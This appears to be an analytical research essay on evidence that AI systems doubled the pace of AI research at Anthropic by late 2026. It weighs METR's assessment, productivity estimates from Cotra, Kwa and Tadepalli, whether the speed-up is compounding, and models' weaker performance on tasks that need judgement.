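Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal for forecasts of a takeoff, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

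Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's estimate is not independent of Anthropic's, because METR worked from Anthropic's records. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

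### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, while other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

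In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Such reports have been badly wrong before. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. The results became unreliable because so many programmers didn't want to work without AI and stayed away. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become more useful, but it doesn't show by how much.

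Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a figure as high as 12 is roughly what a doubling of progress would require. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) The argument starts from the growth of effective compute. If $g_s$ is the growth rate from software and $g_c$ the growth rate from training compute, total progress is $g_s + g_c$. To double the total while $g_c$ stays the same, software has to improve faster by a factor of

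$$\frac{2(g_s+g_c)-g_c}{g_s} = 2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

That is 3 if training compute and software used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, and only labour increases, then labour has to grow by the square of the gain in software progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the boost has to be larger. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that it has to be about 10 times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

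Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues dispute some of the assumptions, gets a much lower figure from different data. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If code output rises by a factor $M$, researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives their total gain as

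$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

when $\beta$ is one half. The answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved much of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce so much of it. If it is a very good substitute, they will code nearly all day, and a speed-up of about four is enough to explain the extra code. The total gain comes out at around three in both cases.

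It matters more whether a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line was before. Allowing for wordier code lowers the estimate to about two, and some of the new code may be for tools that nobody would have bothered to build by hand. Kwa's best guess for the effect of coding agents alone is 2.5.

Estimates of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers thus run from 2.5 to 12, although the lower one describes an earlier period and only part of their work. The uncertainty about the company's progress is smaller, because the supply of chips dampens the effect of extra labour. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research progress is proportional to

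$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is labour and $K$ is computing power for research. With $K$ fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

#### The chips behind the experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same formula to dispute METR's 80%. When a company's researchers have many more ideas to test, it has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did this in proportion to the help from AI, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This is because labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale when labour and research computing power grow by the same factor, and some of the extra labour comes from newly hired people. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since the chips that run experiments are a separate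 input.

If Anthropic bought those chips because AI had made its researchers so productive, they can be counted as part of AI's contribution, since the acceleration would have been much smaller without AI. But a software intelligence explosion has to continue while the stock of chips grows little, so to the extent that Anthropic's acceleration came from adding chips for experiments, it is a poor guide to what AI labour could do with a fixed stock.

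Cotra's tenfold gain in labour and METR's doubling of progress happen to match Davidson's rough numbers for AI-human parity, yet Anthropic's AI systems were nowhere near replacing its researchers. The estimates may be too high, or some of the speed-up may have come from extra chips. AI assistants may also be more useful alongside people than Davidson assumed. If they are, a company can get a large speed-up before it has AI that could do research alone, and so before it has solved whatever learning problems prevent full automation.

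### Whether the speed-up compounds

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average rates of progress in two periods, so it can't show whether the rate was still rising at the end. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after. If it rises by another 19 the next year, AI has given research a large but one-time boost, but if it rises by 35, the speed-up is probably compounding.

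Indirect evidence suggests that AI's contribution is still growing. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* collects figures from AI companies. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

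The rise from 1% to 26% is very fast, but it explains only a small part of the acceleration. By Amdahl's law, which Lambert applies to AI research, automating 26% of the work makes the staff at most about 1.35 times as fast. The limit is 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so a company that still needed people for the last tenth of its research could be far from the pace of full automation.

The code figures that Kwa cites also rose quickly. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. It grew by a factor of 2.3 and then 1.4. These figures don't show growth speeding up, though three quarters are too few to establish a trend, and the larger increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos.

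A randomised experiment gives cleaner evidence that newer models help more. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Some worked with Opus 4.6 and others with the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If every new model sped up all of AI research this much, the gains would compound quickly. But this was a pilot with a single task, which could be scored exactly by running time.

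Cotra's argument about easy ideas also applies to compounding. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the human workforce grows only at its usual rate, then AI's help has to grow about as fast as the difficulty of the research just to keep progress at twice its old speed. For progress to keep accelerating, the help has to grow faster. Cotra regards this as a reasonable default expectation, and calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each gain in ability keeps bringing a similar gain in research speed, which is the assumption growth models leave most uncertain.

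The forecasting record gives some reason to take this seriously. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In April, Anthropic described the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling, but by early November it told investors that it might imminently meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires about a doubling. Anthropic has much at stake and used different methods for the two statements, so they are only weak evidence of compounding. Another year of scores would be more informative, because the index should bend upwards a second time in 2027 if the speed-up compounds at anything like the rate that Cotra considers.

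### Tasks that need judgement

The acceleration is clearest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of AI progress and found one on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and both suit reinforcement learning. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test whose format had not been a focus of recent training. The data from before reasoning models covered only about a year, so Epoch could have missed a change. Even so, this pattern would fit with models improving fastest at the kinds of task they were trained on.

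METR's time horizon chart showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. To test a wider range of abilities, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks that depend on judgement.

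In one of these tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The second result suggests that models still have less of what Byrnes calls discernment than people do.

Kirgis and colleagues had found similar evidence earlier in the year, in an experiment where human authors rejected two AI-written papers. AI research includes designing evaluations and testing ideas properly, so these failures matter for whether AI could run the whole research loop. They are less of an obstacle to speeding up research, because people can supply the judgement while AI does the rest. Anthropic itself wrote in April that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

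### What the mathematical results add

Mathematics is another test of how far models can get beyond what they learned in training. The Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 88 hours had been open for decades, so its solution cannot have been in the training text. The system also had to get a series of intermediate results right, because later results in a long proof rely on earlier ones.

In Byrnes's terms, the AI generated ideas and built on the ones it kept. It did so for several days, and if its weights were frozen, as they normally are in use, it must have carried its results forward in writing. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that notes cannot replace learning. But mathematics is the field where a computer can do much of the selecting, since it can reject any step that doesn't follow. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the same system would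 do with philosophical arguments or research plans.

A new proof also doesn't have to contain a new concept. It can use only existing textbook definitions, combined in ways that nobody had tried. Toby Ord's complaint that AI had not asked powerful questions or opened up new fields is about concepts, and solving a problem that people had already posed doesn't answer it. Better evidence would be a definition introduced by an AI that turned out to be necessary for later work by people or machines. Byrnes's experiment with the missing linear algebra would be a test of this kind.

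The distinction matters only to the extent that AI research needs new concepts. Making a training program run faster is more like proving a stated theorem, and AI systems are already very good at it. Inventing a new way for machines to learn may be more like founding a field, although Patel argues that even the transformer combined known parts.

### Whether learning itself has improved

None of these measurements tracks how well AI systems learn. The capability index measures what models can do after training. Lines of code, the share of work that AI completes and the staff polls all measure output. A model could improve on all of these measurements because its developers had built more practice tasks, even if it still needed as many attempts to learn each task.

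Cotra's inference that software is improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before is closer to evidence of improvement in learning, but it concerns the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Better data can also reduce that, as Patel and Han found. METR saw internal measurements of training and reinforcement learning, some of which might show whether models now need fewer examples, but little of that evidence is public.

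AI research at Anthropic had sped up considerably by the autumn of 2026, perhaps to twice its former pace, although continual learning was still unsolved. So AI systems did not have to learn as people do to speed up research. The evidence that they could also take over the work people still do is much weaker, because that work includes the judgement they are worst at.

METR's randomised experiment compared how much of people's time the same task took with different models. It could be adapted to measure learning directly by giving successive models a kind of work that none of them was trained on and recording how many examples each needed to reach the same standard.
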